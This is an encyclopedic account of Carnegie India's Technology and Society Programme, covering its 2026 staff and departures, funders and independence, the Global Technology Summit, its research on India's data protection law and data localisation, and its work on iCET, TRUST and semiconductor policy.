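# Carnegie India's Technology and Society Programme: Staff, Structure and Research

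## The programme in 2026: people, funding and place in Carnegie India

Carnegie India is a think tank in New Delhi and the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Endowment is a nonprofit research institution with its main office in Washington and other centres for China, Europe, the Middle East, and Russia and Eurasia. It was founded in 1910, and its original purpose, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Who We Are*, was to promote international cooperation through research and personal contacts. Carnegie India opened in April 2016, a few months after Igoe (2016) interviewed its first director, C. Raja Mohan, for *India's newest think tank chief talks global leadership*.

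Carnegie India divides its research into three programmes, which it calls interrelated. Political Economy covers economic regulation, public institutions and sectors such as finance and land. Security Studies covers foreign and security policy, especially the relationship with China, India's borders and the Indo-Pacific. The Technology and Society Programme covers technology policy. It had the most people of the three in about November 2024, when ten of the eighteen experts Carnegie India listed had the programme's name in their titles, compared with three for Security Studies.

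The programme has five declared areas of work, as Carnegie India's *Technology and Society* page set them out on 27 October 2026:

- Data: privacy, data governance, access to data and the movement of data across borders.
- Strategic technologies: industrial policy for semiconductors, space policy, new defence technologies and export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods, software or technology abroad.
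- Emerging technologies: biosafety and biosecurity, the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), the military uses of AI, and access to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and related systems needed to train and run AI models.
- Digital public infrastructure (DPI): shared digital systems, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange, on which public and private services run.
- Strategic partnerships: mainly TRUST, the technology initiative that India and the United States announced in February 2025, with work just starting on the Trade and Technology Council between India and the European Union.

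This is much wider than the programme's remit a few years earlier. In a fundraising appeal from about 2022, Carnegie India described the programme as covering data, encryption, digital currencies and payments, and possible global rules for technology. That description did not mention semiconductors or AI.

### The team in October 2026

The programme's page listed eight people on 27 October 2026. Seven held posts at the centre and one was a nonresident scholar, an expert affiliated with the centre whose main job is elsewhere.

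- Konark Bhandari, fellow. Bhandari is a lawyer who used to work at the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, and before that at a law firm in Singapore. Carnegie India's profile of Bhandari lists three subjects: competition rules for digital companies, the regulation of India's space industry, and semiconductors.
- Nidhi Singh, associate fellow. She works on data governance and AI, with an interest in how technology law looks from Asia and from poorer countries. She came from the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University Delhi, according to her profile. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment still listed her as a senior research analyst and programme manager, so her promotion is recent.
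- Tejas Bharadwaj, senior research analyst. Bharadwaj trained as a lawyer and won a prize in 2020 for a paper on protecting dark skies from satellite constellations. Besides space law, his profile covers cybersecurity, defence technology partnerships and military AI, including lethal autonomous weapons systems (weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, though the definition is disputed).
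- Shruti Mittal, research analyst. Her subjects are semiconductor industrial policy, AI governance and what the centre calls open approaches to development for the Global South. Her profile records earlier work at a Delhi policy advisory firm, where she advised Indian companies on online gaming law and compute policy.
- Adarsh Ranjan, research analyst. Ranjan studies India's policy on AI compute and the digital transformation of countries in the Global South. His profile adds an interest in the effect of AI infrastructure on the climate.
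- Charukeshi Bhatt, research analyst. Bhatt works on international security, and in particular on how AI is changing disarmament agreements and security norms, according to her profile.
- Arun K. Singh, senior fellow. Singh spent thirty-seven years in the Indian Foreign Service and was ambassador to the United States, Israel and France. His profile also records a term on India's National Security Advisory Board in 2021–22.
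- R. K. Misra, nonresident scholar, in Bengaluru.

Misra's role is a little unclear. Nobody on the list has the title of programme head, but Carnegie India says Misra, the only nonresident, "drives" the programme and deals with technology innovators and policymakers.

The list may also be out of date, or at least incomplete. It omits Anirudh Suri, whose Carnegie India profile still listed him as a nonresident scholar of the programme earlier in 2026. Either he left during the year or the centre removed him from the list without updating his profile. Suri's main job is managing partner of India Internet Fund, a technology venture capital fund, and he wrote *The Great Tech Game* (2022), a book on technology and geopolitics.

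Biosafety and biosecurity are still among the programme's five declared areas, but none of the eight people's profiles mentions them. No profile names DPI, another declared area, as a subject either, though Ranjan's work on digital transformation and Mittal's on open approaches are close to it. The staff work mainly on semiconductors, AI and military technology. This pattern is mostly the result of staff departures.

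### Departures since 2024

Around mid-2024, Carnegie India listed thirteen people in the programme. Four of them were still there in October 2026: Bhandari, Bharadwaj, Misra and Arun K. Singh. Suri's status is uncertain, and the other eight have left.

Three of the eight were staff researchers. Shruti Sharma, the programme's specialist in biotechnology and biosecurity, rose to associate director. She also coordinated the Global Technology Summit, the annual conference that Carnegie India hosts with India's Ministry of External Affairs. By August 2026, her Carnegie India profile described her as no longer with the centre. Shatakratu Sahu, a former litigator, worked on DPI, AI and the regulation of online platforms, and also managed the programme. He had left by October 2025, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile. Aadya Gupta, an economist, worked on a national compute strategy for India.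 Her profile listed her as a former analyst in July 2026, but she probably left much earlier, since she is missing from the centre's list of about November 2024. None of these profiles gives a next employer.

Amlan Mohanty, who led the centre's work on AI policy from Bengaluru, also left. He is a lawyer and previously ran Google's public policy and government affairs in India. He was a nonresident research fellow in mid-2024. In February 2026 Carnegie India listed him as a fellow and as a nonresident fellow of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Anthropic, the American AI company that makes Claude, then hired him to lead policy and external affairs in India, CIO Insider reported on 10 April 2026 in *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head*. By June Carnegie India had updated his profile to show that he had left.

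The remaining three had been nonresidents with senior jobs elsewhere, so "leaving" meant less in their case:

- Ajay Kumar was India's defence secretary from August 2019 to October 2022 and later a nonresident senior fellow. On 15 May 2025 he took office as chairman of the Union Public Service Commission, the body that recruits India's senior civil servants, according to News On AIR's *Ajay Kumar takes oath as new UPSC Chairman* (2025). That appointment may well explain why the Carnegie Endowment's profile of Kumar now calls him a former fellow, though the profile does not give a reason.
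- Susmita Mohanty runs Spaceport SARABHAI, a think tank on space policy. She already held that job while she was at Carnegie India, so it is not where she went next. Her profile listed her as a former scholar by June 2026.
- Anantha S., a technology executive, was a former scholar by April 2026. Carnegie India's profile of Anantha S. gives his current job as senior vice president at Invest India, the national investment promotion agency.

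The eighth is the former director, Rudra Chaudhuri, whose departure affected the whole centre.

The programme's list had thirteen people in mid-2024 and eight in October 2026. The drop was among the nonresidents, a group of former officials, executives and investors that fell from seven to one. The staff grew from six, counting the director, to seven, but became more junior. Four of the seven are analysts, and three of those four (Mittal, Ranjan and Bhatt) joined the list after mid-2024.

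Ananth Padmanabhan, an earlier fellow who worked on technology and regulation, has also left the centre, according to the Carnegie Endowment. He is a lawyer and wrote a treatise on Indian intellectual property law.

### Where the three programmes overlap

Some of Carnegie India's work on data protection falls outside the Technology and Society programme. Anirudh Burman wrote papers on India's data protection bill, on encryption policy and on data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country, but Carnegie India's profile of him places him in Political Economy. This fits the rest of his work, which was about how the Indian state regulates land titles, farm markets and finance. He approached data in the same way, asking whether a regulator could do its job. Burman was associate research director of the centre, and he had also left by June 2026.

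The division between Technology and Society and Security Studies is even less clear. Many think tanks would place autonomous weapons, military AI and disarmament in a security programme. At Carnegie India, Bharadwaj and Bhatt work on these subjects within Technology and Society, whose declared areas include defence technologies and the military applications of AI. In its appeal of about 2022, however, Carnegie India listed India's "technological innovations" among the subjects of Security Studies. Chaudhuri was formally affiliated with both programmes, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile.

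Partnerships with other governments make the programmes even harder to separate. The centre's working group on technology ties between India and the United States draws on experts from within Carnegie India and covers defence, energy and space along with AI and chips. Arun K. Singh, a career diplomat who dealt with Pakistan, Afghanistan and Iran, belongs to the technology programme. Affiliations seem to depend more on people and their methods than on subjects, so counting the centre's technology output by programme label will give the wrong total.

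### The change of director

Chaudhuri, a historian of South Asian diplomacy, had led Carnegie India since 2018, on leave from King's College London for the first years. His interests included emerging technologies and the use of DPI in diplomacy, and he and his team convened the Global Technology Summit. The Carnegie Endowment still listed him as director on 23 January 2026. On 3 February, Carnegie India (2026) announced that Anit Mukherjee would succeed him in July and that Arun K. Singh would take "a leadership role" until then. In the announcement, Carnegie India did not explain why Chaudhuri was leaving or say what he would do next.

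Mukherjee was in place by August 2026. He is a former Indian Army major who earned a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University, spent ten years in Singapore and then taught at the King's India Institute in London. His best-known book, *The Absent Dialogue* (2019), is about relations between India's politicians, bureaucrats and soldiers. Carnegie India's profile lists his expertise as India, South Asia, security and defence, but not technology, which was listed on Chaudhuri's.

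Three or four months is too short a time to judge whether the centre will drift towards defence under Mukherjee. It may, and the shift would be small, since the programme already has two people on military technology. But the five areas in October 2026 were the same ones that Carnegie India had listed in March, before he arrived. In the announcement of his appointment, Evan Feigenbaum, the Endowment's vice president for studies, named the export of Indian digital technologies as part of what makes the centre's subject exciting, so the Washington office, at least, did not present the appointment as a turn away from technology.

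In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) in Washington also announced a change of president. Avril Haines, formerly the US director of national intelligence, would take over from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on 28 September. Cuéllar then became the first chief global affairs officer of Anthropic, which had hired Mohanty in the spring.

### Funding and independence

Many of the programme's funders are companies whose business depends on the policies it studies. The October 2026 list names twenty-one funders and does not include Anthropic. The technology companies are Meta India, WhatsApp India, Google India, Amazon India, AWS India, Microsoft India, LinkedIn India, Salesforce India, SAP India, Intel India, Qualcomm India and TCS, the Indian software group. The list also includes Walmart India, the payments company BillDesk, and the biotechnology companies Biocon and Syngene. The remaining funders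 are Tata Trusts, Nilekani Philanthropies, the businesspeople Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw and Mohandas Pai, and the National Payments Corporation of India, which operates the country's main instant payment system.

Several of these funders are connected. For example, WhatsApp is part of Meta, AWS is part of Amazon, LinkedIn is part of Microsoft, and Mazumdar-Shaw founded Biocon. Counting connected names as one leaves about fifteen funders. The list has barely changed since mid-2024, when it had every name except TCS. It gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether the programme depends on one or two large donors or many small ones. India's Ministry of External Affairs also supports the Global Technology Summit.

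According to Carnegie India's appeal, donors can add to a permanent endowment, support a whole programme or pay for a particular project. The appeal's examples of projects included data privacy, encryption and central bank digital currencies.

Under the funding policy in Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie*, donors may not approve drafts in advance, help decide who takes part in a project, or influence its findings or recommendations. The Endowment refuses money with a quid pro quo, including anything that looks like a fee for a service. Every year it publishes a list of its donors, grouped by size of gift. Donors may ask to stay anonymous because of political sensitivities in the regions where Carnegie works, but this is rare and needs the board's approval. Neither the Endowment nor Carnegie India takes institutional positions on policy, so a programme paper that calls for a law gives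 its authors' views, not Carnegie India's.

The most detailed published criticism is from 2017, when the journalist Urvashi Sarkar examined in the Indian news site *The Wire* why American think tanks had opened offices in India and who paid for them. Her main example was the American F-16 fighter, which the Carnegie scholar Ashley Tellis had long argued India should consider. In 2017 the Tata group and the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, announced that they would build it together in India. Tata Sons had given the Endowment between $100,000 and $249,999 in the year covered by its 2016 report, and Lockheed Martin up to $24,999. Tellis had also just been appointed to a new Tata Chair at the Endowment.

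Tellis replied that he had published his conclusions years before either company gave Carnegie money. The dates support him on his original judgement, which he made in 2009 or earlier, but he published on the subject again in 2016 and 2017, when both companies were donors. Shivnath Thukral, then managing director of Carnegie India, first told Sarkar that the Endowment as a whole had never received money from Lockheed Martin. When she pointed to the annual report, he said that he had meant Carnegie India, a separate company under Indian law, and that Lockheed Martin's gift to the Endowment was general support, not tied to any project or scholar.

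Sarkar's wider argument was about common interests. She reported that Sunil Mittal, the telecoms billionaire, had made it his personal mission to bring Carnegie to Delhi, and she quoted the defence writer Ajai Shukla, who called foreign think tanks "a lobbying tool for a plethora of commercial interests". She also cited Jessica Mathews, a former Carnegie president, who said in 2007 that becoming a global institution was the best way to advance core American interests. But Carnegie's managers said at the launch of the Indian centre that they cared more about bringing international perspectives to Washington than about passing on its directives.

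Sarkar established that donors, scholars and officials moved in the same circles and often wanted the same things, but none of this is evidence about the Technology and Society Programme as such. Her main case concerned a defence scholar and an aircraft, and even there she did not show that a donor had changed a finding. The funding policy does not really address these ties. It stops a donor from editing a paper, but a donor can still pay for the subjects it would like to see studied or choose an institution whose scholars already agree with it.

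This matters most for the programme's work on DPI. The website of Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, which presents Carnegie India as a grantee, describes the centre's work there as "advancing the development" of DPI and bringing together the governments, funders and companies that build it. Nandan Nilekani, Rohini Nilekani's husband, led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and the National Payments Corporation runs another large part of the same infrastructure. So the programme openly supports DPI, and some of its funders built DPI. The donor list doesn't show whether the funding shaped this view or the view attracted the funding. A better test is whether the programme's papers deal seriously with what can go wrong with such systems.

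## From 2016: the technology summit, digital regulation and personal data

Technology was one of Carnegie India's subjects before the centre opened. In January 2016, according to *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016), the Carnegie Endowment gave the centre three subjects: the political economy of reform, foreign and security policy, and the role of innovation and technology in India's domestic change and foreign relations. The centre's three programmes in 2026 cover almost the same subjects.

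The centre took up the third subject in its first year. On 6 and 7 December 2016 it held the first Global Technology Summit in Bengaluru, on the future of India's digital economy. According to Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016), the centre edited an issue of the magazine *Seminar* called "Digital Dividend" before the event. It also set up a Technology Forum Initiative, backed by Indian technology leaders and meant to bring innovators and policymakers closer together through research. The initiative looks like the programme's forerunner, though Carnegie India does not call it that.

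Ananth Padmanabhan, the early fellow who worked on regulation and innovation, was more critical of India's digital systems than the programme later became. In June 2018, he and Madhav Khosla published an article in the Indian news site ThePrint about three features of the Aadhaar identity system that they thought put constitutional rights at risk. Burman (2020), in *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?*, cited the article for the complaint that storing metadata, such as where a person used Aadhaar, was a serious breach of privacy.

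It isn't clear when the programme got its name. The December 2018 summit had the theme "Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right". By March 2020, Carnegie India was using "Technology and Society" as the name of a research programme, and it published Burman's paper under that name that month, although he belonged to Political Economy. The centre's website now lists even the 2016 summit under Technology and Society, but the centre could have added that label years later.

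### The summit up to its tenth edition

The early summits were mostly about how to regulate technology without holding it back. The 2018 edition, again in Bengaluru, opened with student workshops on data, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. These were followed by two days of discussion on subjects such as digital payments, 5G networks and the ethics of gene editing, according to Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018). By 2026 the summit had moved to New Delhi, and much more of it was about geopolitics. The Ministry of External Affairs, which "supported" the first summit, now co-hosts the event.

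The tenth summit took place in 2026, the eleventh year counting from 2016. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* page has reports for every year from 2016 to 2023 and for 2025, so the numbering works only if there was no summit in 2024. In both 2024 and 2025, the centre held a separate event, the Innovation Dialogue, which deals with the more technical side of policy and brings in engineers, start-ups and investors.

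For the tenth summit, on 2–4 December 2026, the theme was *Pravaah*, or "flow", meaning the movement of technology, data and ideas across borders. The organisers planned ten closed sessions and more than twenty-five public ones, and expected over 350 speakers and participants from more than twenty countries, as IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026) reported the day before the opening. These are plans and expectations, not a count of who came. There were four tracks:

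- AI at scale
- strategic technology partnerships
- security and geopolitics
- digital governance and society

On 3 December, S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, described the world as in an "unstable equilibrium", according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026). He argued that governments and a few institutions used to control the most important technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets, but commercial and open-source technology now spreads too fast and too unevenly for any country to shape the international order as tightly as before. He gave the use of AI by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, as an example of a weaker party gaining from this. Hindustan Times' *Indians must leverage diversity and talent to stay ahead* (2026) reported that he wanted India to respond by building its own capabilities, and that he also called for reliable supply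 chains and trusted partnerships. Carnegie India had announced a similar focus for the summit, on consolidating partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains.

It is hard to tell how much of the summit's planning the programme's researchers do. The summit's former coordinator, Shruti Sharma, has left the centre. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) places the event under the programme but doesn't name an organiser, and the centre invited outside firms to bid for the event's production and management.

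### The 2019 data protection bill

The programme's early research on data followed the long debate over India's first general privacy law. In August 2017 the Supreme Court held in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the constitution protects a right to privacy, including privacy of personal information. A committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna drafted a bill in 2018, and the government introduced its own version in parliament in December 2019. Both drew on the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Burman's *Will a GDPR-Style Data Protection Law Work for India?* (2019) had already examined the European model, and his March 2020 paper critiqued the bill in full.

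The bill would have made consent the normal condition for using personal data. Consent would have to be free, informed, clear and specific, and people could withdraw it. Companies could collect only the data they needed for a stated purpose and would have to delete it afterwards. A new Data Protection Authority would write and enforce detailed regulations for the whole economy.

Burman's basic objection was that the bill treated privacy as an end in itself. Indian courts had mostly used privacy to protect people from particular harms, such as night-time police visits or telephone tapping, and he wanted the law to do the same. A law against specific injuries, such as fraud, identity theft or unconstitutional discrimination, would need fewer rules and a smaller regulator.

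Burman's evidence against consent came from studies of how people behave online. In one, from 2011, users of a large software company spent a median of six seconds on the licence agreement, and no more than 8 percent read all of it. In another, which followed more than 48,000 visitors to ninety software companies, about two in a thousand retail shoppers opened the agreement. Burman expected that longer notices would make this worse, and that people might become more careless if they thought the law was protecting them.

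He cited a British government estimate that the GDPR would cost the United Kingdom a net £2.1 billion over fourteen years. India had about 63 million businesses, of which only some 4,000 were large. The bill exempted small firms only if they processed data manually, so a small shop that used a computer could lose the exemption.

He also doubted that the Indian state could run such a system. India scored well below France, Germany and the United Kingdom in a comparison of regulatory quality, and the authority would have to oversee banks, hospitals and grocers without expert knowledge of any of them. He thought the authority might produce a lot of rules without caring about results, or punish companies harshly to look effective. The privacy bill also let the government exempt any of its own agencies and choose the safeguards for them, so it could increase surveillance.

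The Srikrishna committee had a good answer on consent. It agreed that consent on the internet "does not work", but it blamed the way companies ask for consent rather than the idea itself. It also defended purpose limits as a check on power. Under these limits, a company should use data only in ways that the person would reasonably expect. Such limits also protect people who never read the notice.

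Burman proposed that the law uphold any contract a user had willingly accepted, except for a list of banned terms. This proposal relies on consent even more than the bill did, and his studies of unread agreements count against it. He also criticised the committee for having no evidence on how Indians value their privacy, but his own figures came from other countries.

Privacy advocates based their case on the constitution instead of on costs. Sinha, Hickok and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *General Comments to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019*, written for the Indian research group Centre for Internet and Society, that the state may restrict a fundamental right only through a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to it. They held that a government notification could not override the right. On this view, people do not have to show an injury before the law protects them, which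 is the main disagreement with Burman. But both sides opposed the open-ended exemption for state agencies.

### Keeping data in India

The 2019 bill also had rules on data localisation. Ordinary personal data could leave the country freely. Companies could send "sensitive" data abroad for processing under certain conditions but had to keep it stored in India. "Critical" data, which the bill left undefined, could hardly leave at all.

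In a ThePrint series leading up to the 2019 summit, Burman (2019) argued that the debate on data localisation needed clearer objectives and a proper comparison of alternatives. Burman and Sharma (2021) tried to supply both in *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* They found four official aims: faster police access to data, economic growth, protection from foreign surveillance and better enforcement of privacy law. They set aside the last two because India already localised government data and could enforce its law by making foreign companies register there. They then scored nine policies on the first two.

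For police access, each policy got marks out of ten on four criteria, with high marks for low risk. The authors multiplied the marks by weights and added them up:

Score = (31 × scope of access) + (50 × speed of access) + (5 × risk of foreign retaliation) + (14 × risk of losing data if foreign firms leave)

The existing system had no general data localisation requirement, and police asked for foreign data through mutual legal assistance treaties. These requests took about ten months on average. The system scored 6, 3, 9 and 9, for a total of 507 out of 1,000.

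The policies that did best combined free movement of data with agreements giving Indian police direct access to it. Localisation did much less, because American law restricts what American companies may hand to a foreign government wherever they store the data, including in India.

The ranking is less solid than its numerical scores make it look. Burman and Sharma chose the weights by judgement, and half the total depends on speed. They also assumed an ideal agreement, under which Indian police could go straight to a company in any serious case without a diplomatic or judicial process abroad. They acknowledged that the main existing agreements are narrower. They therefore showed that a very good treaty would be better than localisation, but did not show that India could get one.

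Supporters of localisation can fairly reply that India can do it by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Data Localization* raises concerns about surveillance and security but accepts that local storage would let the government avoid long delays in getting data from other jurisdictions. Burman and Sharma partly agree that localisation could speed up access to data, at least when European companies hold it, since EU law had no equivalent of the American restriction. The disagreement is mostly about American companies, which hold most of the data.

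The authors expected free movement of data to be best for growth, but they found that local storage could also help, because it would increase demand for data centres and might give Indian firms a slight advantage. They cited an estimate that a Facebook data centre in Sweden would create 4,500 jobs, directly and indirectly, over its life. The gain for India would depend on how much equipment it had to import and whether other countries retaliated. This was a change from Burman's 2020 paper, in which he said that nobody had shown any economic benefit from localisation. But the authors rejected the popular argument that localisation would give Indian start-ups more data, since a foreign company that stores data in India still controls it.

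### The law as passed

The government withdrew the 2019 bill, published a much shorter draft in November 2022 and passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. Burman (2023), in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, compared the Act with the earlier versions. The main changes were these:

| Subject | 2019 bill | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | An authority with wide powers to make regulations | A board that investigates and fines but makes no regulations |
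| Data leaving India | Restrictions on sensitive and critical data | Free, except to countries the government names |
| Non-personal data | Government could demand it from companies | No such power |
| Largest fine | 4 percent of worldwide turnover or 150 million rupees, whichever is higher | 2.5 billion rupees (about $30.5 million) |
| Criminal offences | One, for re-identifying people in anonymised data | None |
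| State agencies | Government could exempt any agency | Government can exempt agencies for reasons such as security and public order |

Burman welcomed the Act as "modest and pragmatic". It would cost businesses less and let companies work out good practice for themselves instead of following detailed instructions. The Act left out several things he had criticised, but this does not show that his papers had much influence. He attributed the change to problems with the GDPR that had become visible by 2022, and to years of debate that had given critics time to make their case.

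He was much less happy with the state's powers. Once a person has consented to receive one government benefit, agencies can use their data to provide others without asking again, which could encourage the government to combine its databases. For five years after the Act begins, the government can also exempt any business from any part of it, with no limit on how long the exemption lasts. Sinha and colleagues' objection to exemption by notification applies to the new law too.

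Burman had a different concern about the board than about the old authority. The board has too little power to over-regulate, but the government appoints its members, only one of them has to be a legal expert, and the chairperson could leave that member out of a case. The government also writes the rules. Burman noted that India had usually tried to improve economic regulation by moving this kind of power to independent agencies. He accepted that a ministry might build up some expertise first, as had happened in telecoms and insurance. This part of the paper is a legal analysis of what could go wrong, since there were no decisions to study yet.

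### The rules and the empty board

The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, after receiving 6,915 comments. The rules partly bring back localisation. The government may require organisations that handle the most data or the most sensitive data to store some categories of it in India, according to its explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). Burman had warned in 2023 that localisation could return, though he expected it to come from industry regulators, such as the central bank.

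The Act also revised the exemption for personal information in the Right to Information Act, which Indians use to get government documents. The Press Information Bureau maintains that officials can still release such information when the public interest outweighs the harm. Burman's 2023 paper does not discuss this change, although it affects the balance between citizens and the state, which concerned him.

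The rules take effect in stages. Those setting up the board applied immediately, and the framework for consent managers (companies that help people give and withdraw consent) followed in November 2026, as Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* had reported. The main duties and penalties begin in May 2027. In October 2026, India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covered a further order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

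The board still had no members in mid-November 2026. The ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May, but an official said it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Rijo (2026) pointed out in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that companies could apply to become consent managers, but the board they would apply to had no members. The vacancies support Burman's doubts about state capacity, at least for now, but they do not yet show how well the board will judge cases.

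With Burman gone, the subject falls to Nidhi Singh, who does not appear to have published a comparable study of the 2025 rules.

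## From 2022: semiconductors, digital public infrastructure and technology partnerships

In 2022 the programme began to study what India should build, who should pay for it and which countries would help. Burman's earlier papers on data had been about what the Indian state should restrict and whether it could do so competently. By November 2024 the programme was giving India's government this new kind of advice on a wide range of technologies. *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India* (Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) has chapters on semiconductors, computing power, biotechnology and space exports.

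The change began with the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Joe Biden announced in Tokyo on 24 May 2022. Their national security advisers formally launched it in January 2023. Individual ministries had run most earlier agreements between India and the United States, but the two countries' national security councils ran iCET. Chaudhuri, then the centre's director, thought this was its main advantage, since the councils could coordinate ministries that would otherwise delay each other.

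### The 2022 report on iCET

The programme's staff spent the months after the announcement talking to officials, companies and academics in both countries. Chaudhuri, Priyadarshini and colleagues (2022), in *How Washington and New Delhi Can Further Tech Ties*, then published recommendations in four chapters:

- Scientific collaboration: Priyadarshini D. proposed a dedicated fund for joint projects, with public and private money, because iCET had no fund of its own. A permanent committee under the two security councils would set priorities, and fellowships and competitions could start at once.
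- Space: Bhandari wanted to bring companies into the official working group on civil space, which had paid little attention to commerce since 2005. He also asked Washington to simplify its export rules. It had refused only eleven licence applications for exports to India in 2021, worth $13.7 million, but companies found the paperwork a burden.
- Quantum computing: Arjun Kang Joseph and Shatakratu Sahu recommended a shared forum for government, industry and universities, with a joint fund and a common syllabus. India was a long way behind. It hoped to build a computer with 50 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2026, and IBM already had one with 127.
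- Semiconductors: Bhandari proposed that the two countries jointly develop a processor based on RISC-V, a chip architecture that anyone can use without paying for a licence. He also advised India to give older types of chip as much attention as the most advanced ones, since they were easier to make and in shorter supply.

The Indian and US governments later took several steps similar to those Bhandari recommended. They opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue on export barriers in 2023, and their iCET factsheet of June 2024 listed fellowships and joint defence challenges. India also published a space policy in 2023, but it had been preparing the policy before Bhandari asked for it. By the time his chapter came out, India had already raised its support for older chips to match its support for advanced ones.

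Influence is even harder to trace because the researchers were meeting the officials, and either group could have influenced the other. *The U.S.-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri, Bhandari and Ashima Singh, 2023) summarised unofficial talks that Carnegie India had led with officials and industry from both countries. The article appeared on 24 January 2023, a week before the first official iCET meeting.

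Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, compared iCET's results with what the two leaders had promised in June 2023 and concluded that the initiative was delivering. They acknowledged weaknesses in their method: they had been "participants of a sort" in the process for two years, officials tend to pad joint statements, and nobody can know which deals would have happened anyway. ThePrint reported that they had found success in all six priority areas, including AI and biotechnology. A few months later, however, Chaudhuri wrote that iCET had done better in semiconductors, defence, space and the dialogue on export controls than in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology.

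### From iCET to TRUST

On 13 February 2025, Modi and President Donald Trump announced TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). *100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposals largely on closed meetings at the Global Technology Summit that April.

Some of the 2022 ideas carried over. Chaudhuri still wanted the national security advisers in charge, and thought handing the work to their deputies would be a mistake. Bhandari still favoured older chips, now partly because Chinese companies were rapidly expanding production of them. On space, Tejas Bharadwaj also wanted more commercial cooperation and easier export rules. He found that American arms regulations made it hard for Indian space start-ups to exchange information with their own US affiliates.

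Quantum computing no longer had its own chapter, and the joint RISC-V processor and the general science fund were dropped. AI infrastructure and medicines replaced them. The AI chapter covered power supply, open models, data, regulation and American limits on chip sales to India, and it belongs with the programme's work on AI.

Shruti Sharma wrote the chapter on medicines. Both countries depend on China for active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect. Sharma found that using India's existing plants, many of which already met American standards, would be cheaper and faster than duplicating them in the United States. She suggested that governments could reduce the risk for investors by promising to buy the output in advance, and could counter low Chinese prices with trade safeguards, minimum prices or joint subsidies. The chapter did not cover Bio-X, a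 biotechnology initiative the two governments had announced in June 2024. The online notes *iCET* describe it as still at an early stage.

The biggest change was Bhandari's greater emphasis on trade. In 2022 he had written about shared research and training, but in 2025 both of his formal recommendations were about a trade agreement. He reasoned that because American chip companies get 70–75 percent of their demand from abroad, they would build in India if they could also sell there. India's import licences for used machinery and its customs valuations were obstacles. He also worried that chips packaged in Mexico would enter the United States on better terms than chips packaged in India.

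Bhandari thought a deal was within reach, but in August 2025 Trump imposed 50 percent tariffs on Indian exports. The two governments did not announce a trade framework until 6 February 2026. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) called the tariffs a crisis for the relationship but judged that the technology partnership had remained intact. So official cooperation seems to have depended less on trade than he expected. But his argument was mainly about private investment, which could still suffer.

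Chaudhuri and Bhandari also read American policy differently in the 2025 report. Chaudhuri observed that US officials were avoiding the subject of China and presenting TRUST as purely bilateral. Bhandari thought the administration was determined to separate American supply chains from China's. They could both be right if officials were being tactful, but India's bargaining position depends a good deal on how much the United States wants an alternative to China.

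Carnegie India says its working group on technology ties with the United States is meant to propose policies "aligned with the TRUST initiative's priorities". The group is therefore more likely to improve the governments' agenda than to question it.

### What India subsidises in semiconductors

Chip production has three main stages. Engineers design the circuits, a fabrication plant, or "fab", makes them on silicon wafers, and another plant cuts, packages and tests the finished chips. India subsidises all three through the programme it launched in December 2021 with 760 billion rupees, or about $10 billion. The India Semiconductor Mission, an agency under the electronics ministry, examines the projects.

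Bhandari (2023), in *Is India “Ready” for Semiconductor Manufacturing?*, blamed the failure of India's earlier semiconductor policy, from 2007, on delays, a small home market and low subsidies, which covered only 20 to 25 percent of capital costs. He did not think more money alone would be enough, and gave the example of Chartered Semiconductor, a state-backed company in Singapore that some thought had better technology than Taiwan's TSMC in the 1990s. Taiwan had many chip design firms that worked closely with TSMC, but Singapore had few. Chartered fell behind, and the state investment fund sold it in 2009.

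India has the opposite problem. About a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, but mostly for foreign companies that own the designs and make the chips elsewhere. Bhandari therefore wanted India to attract whole clusters of suppliers. He also suggested making the Semiconductor Mission independent of the ministry, with its own budget and an annual report to parliament. The mission was still under the ministry in 2025.

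The first big investment came from the American memory chip maker Micron, which started building a packaging and testing plant in Gujarat in September 2023. The project cost $2.75 billion. Micron promised up to $825 million, and the Indian and Gujarat governments covered the rest, about 70 percent. Besides the size of the subsidy, Chaudhuri and Bhandari credited the deal to India's decisions to extend support to packaging plants, exempt some imports from duty, and settle Micron's future tax treatment in under six months, when such agreements can take six years.

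They were less clear about what iCET contributed. They accepted that the investment was "not a direct result" of iCET, and that Micron was looking for alternatives to China after Beijing called the company's chips a security risk in May 2023. But they maintained that iCET had played an important part. Their best evidence is insiders' accounts of confidence and speed, which are plausible but difficult to check.

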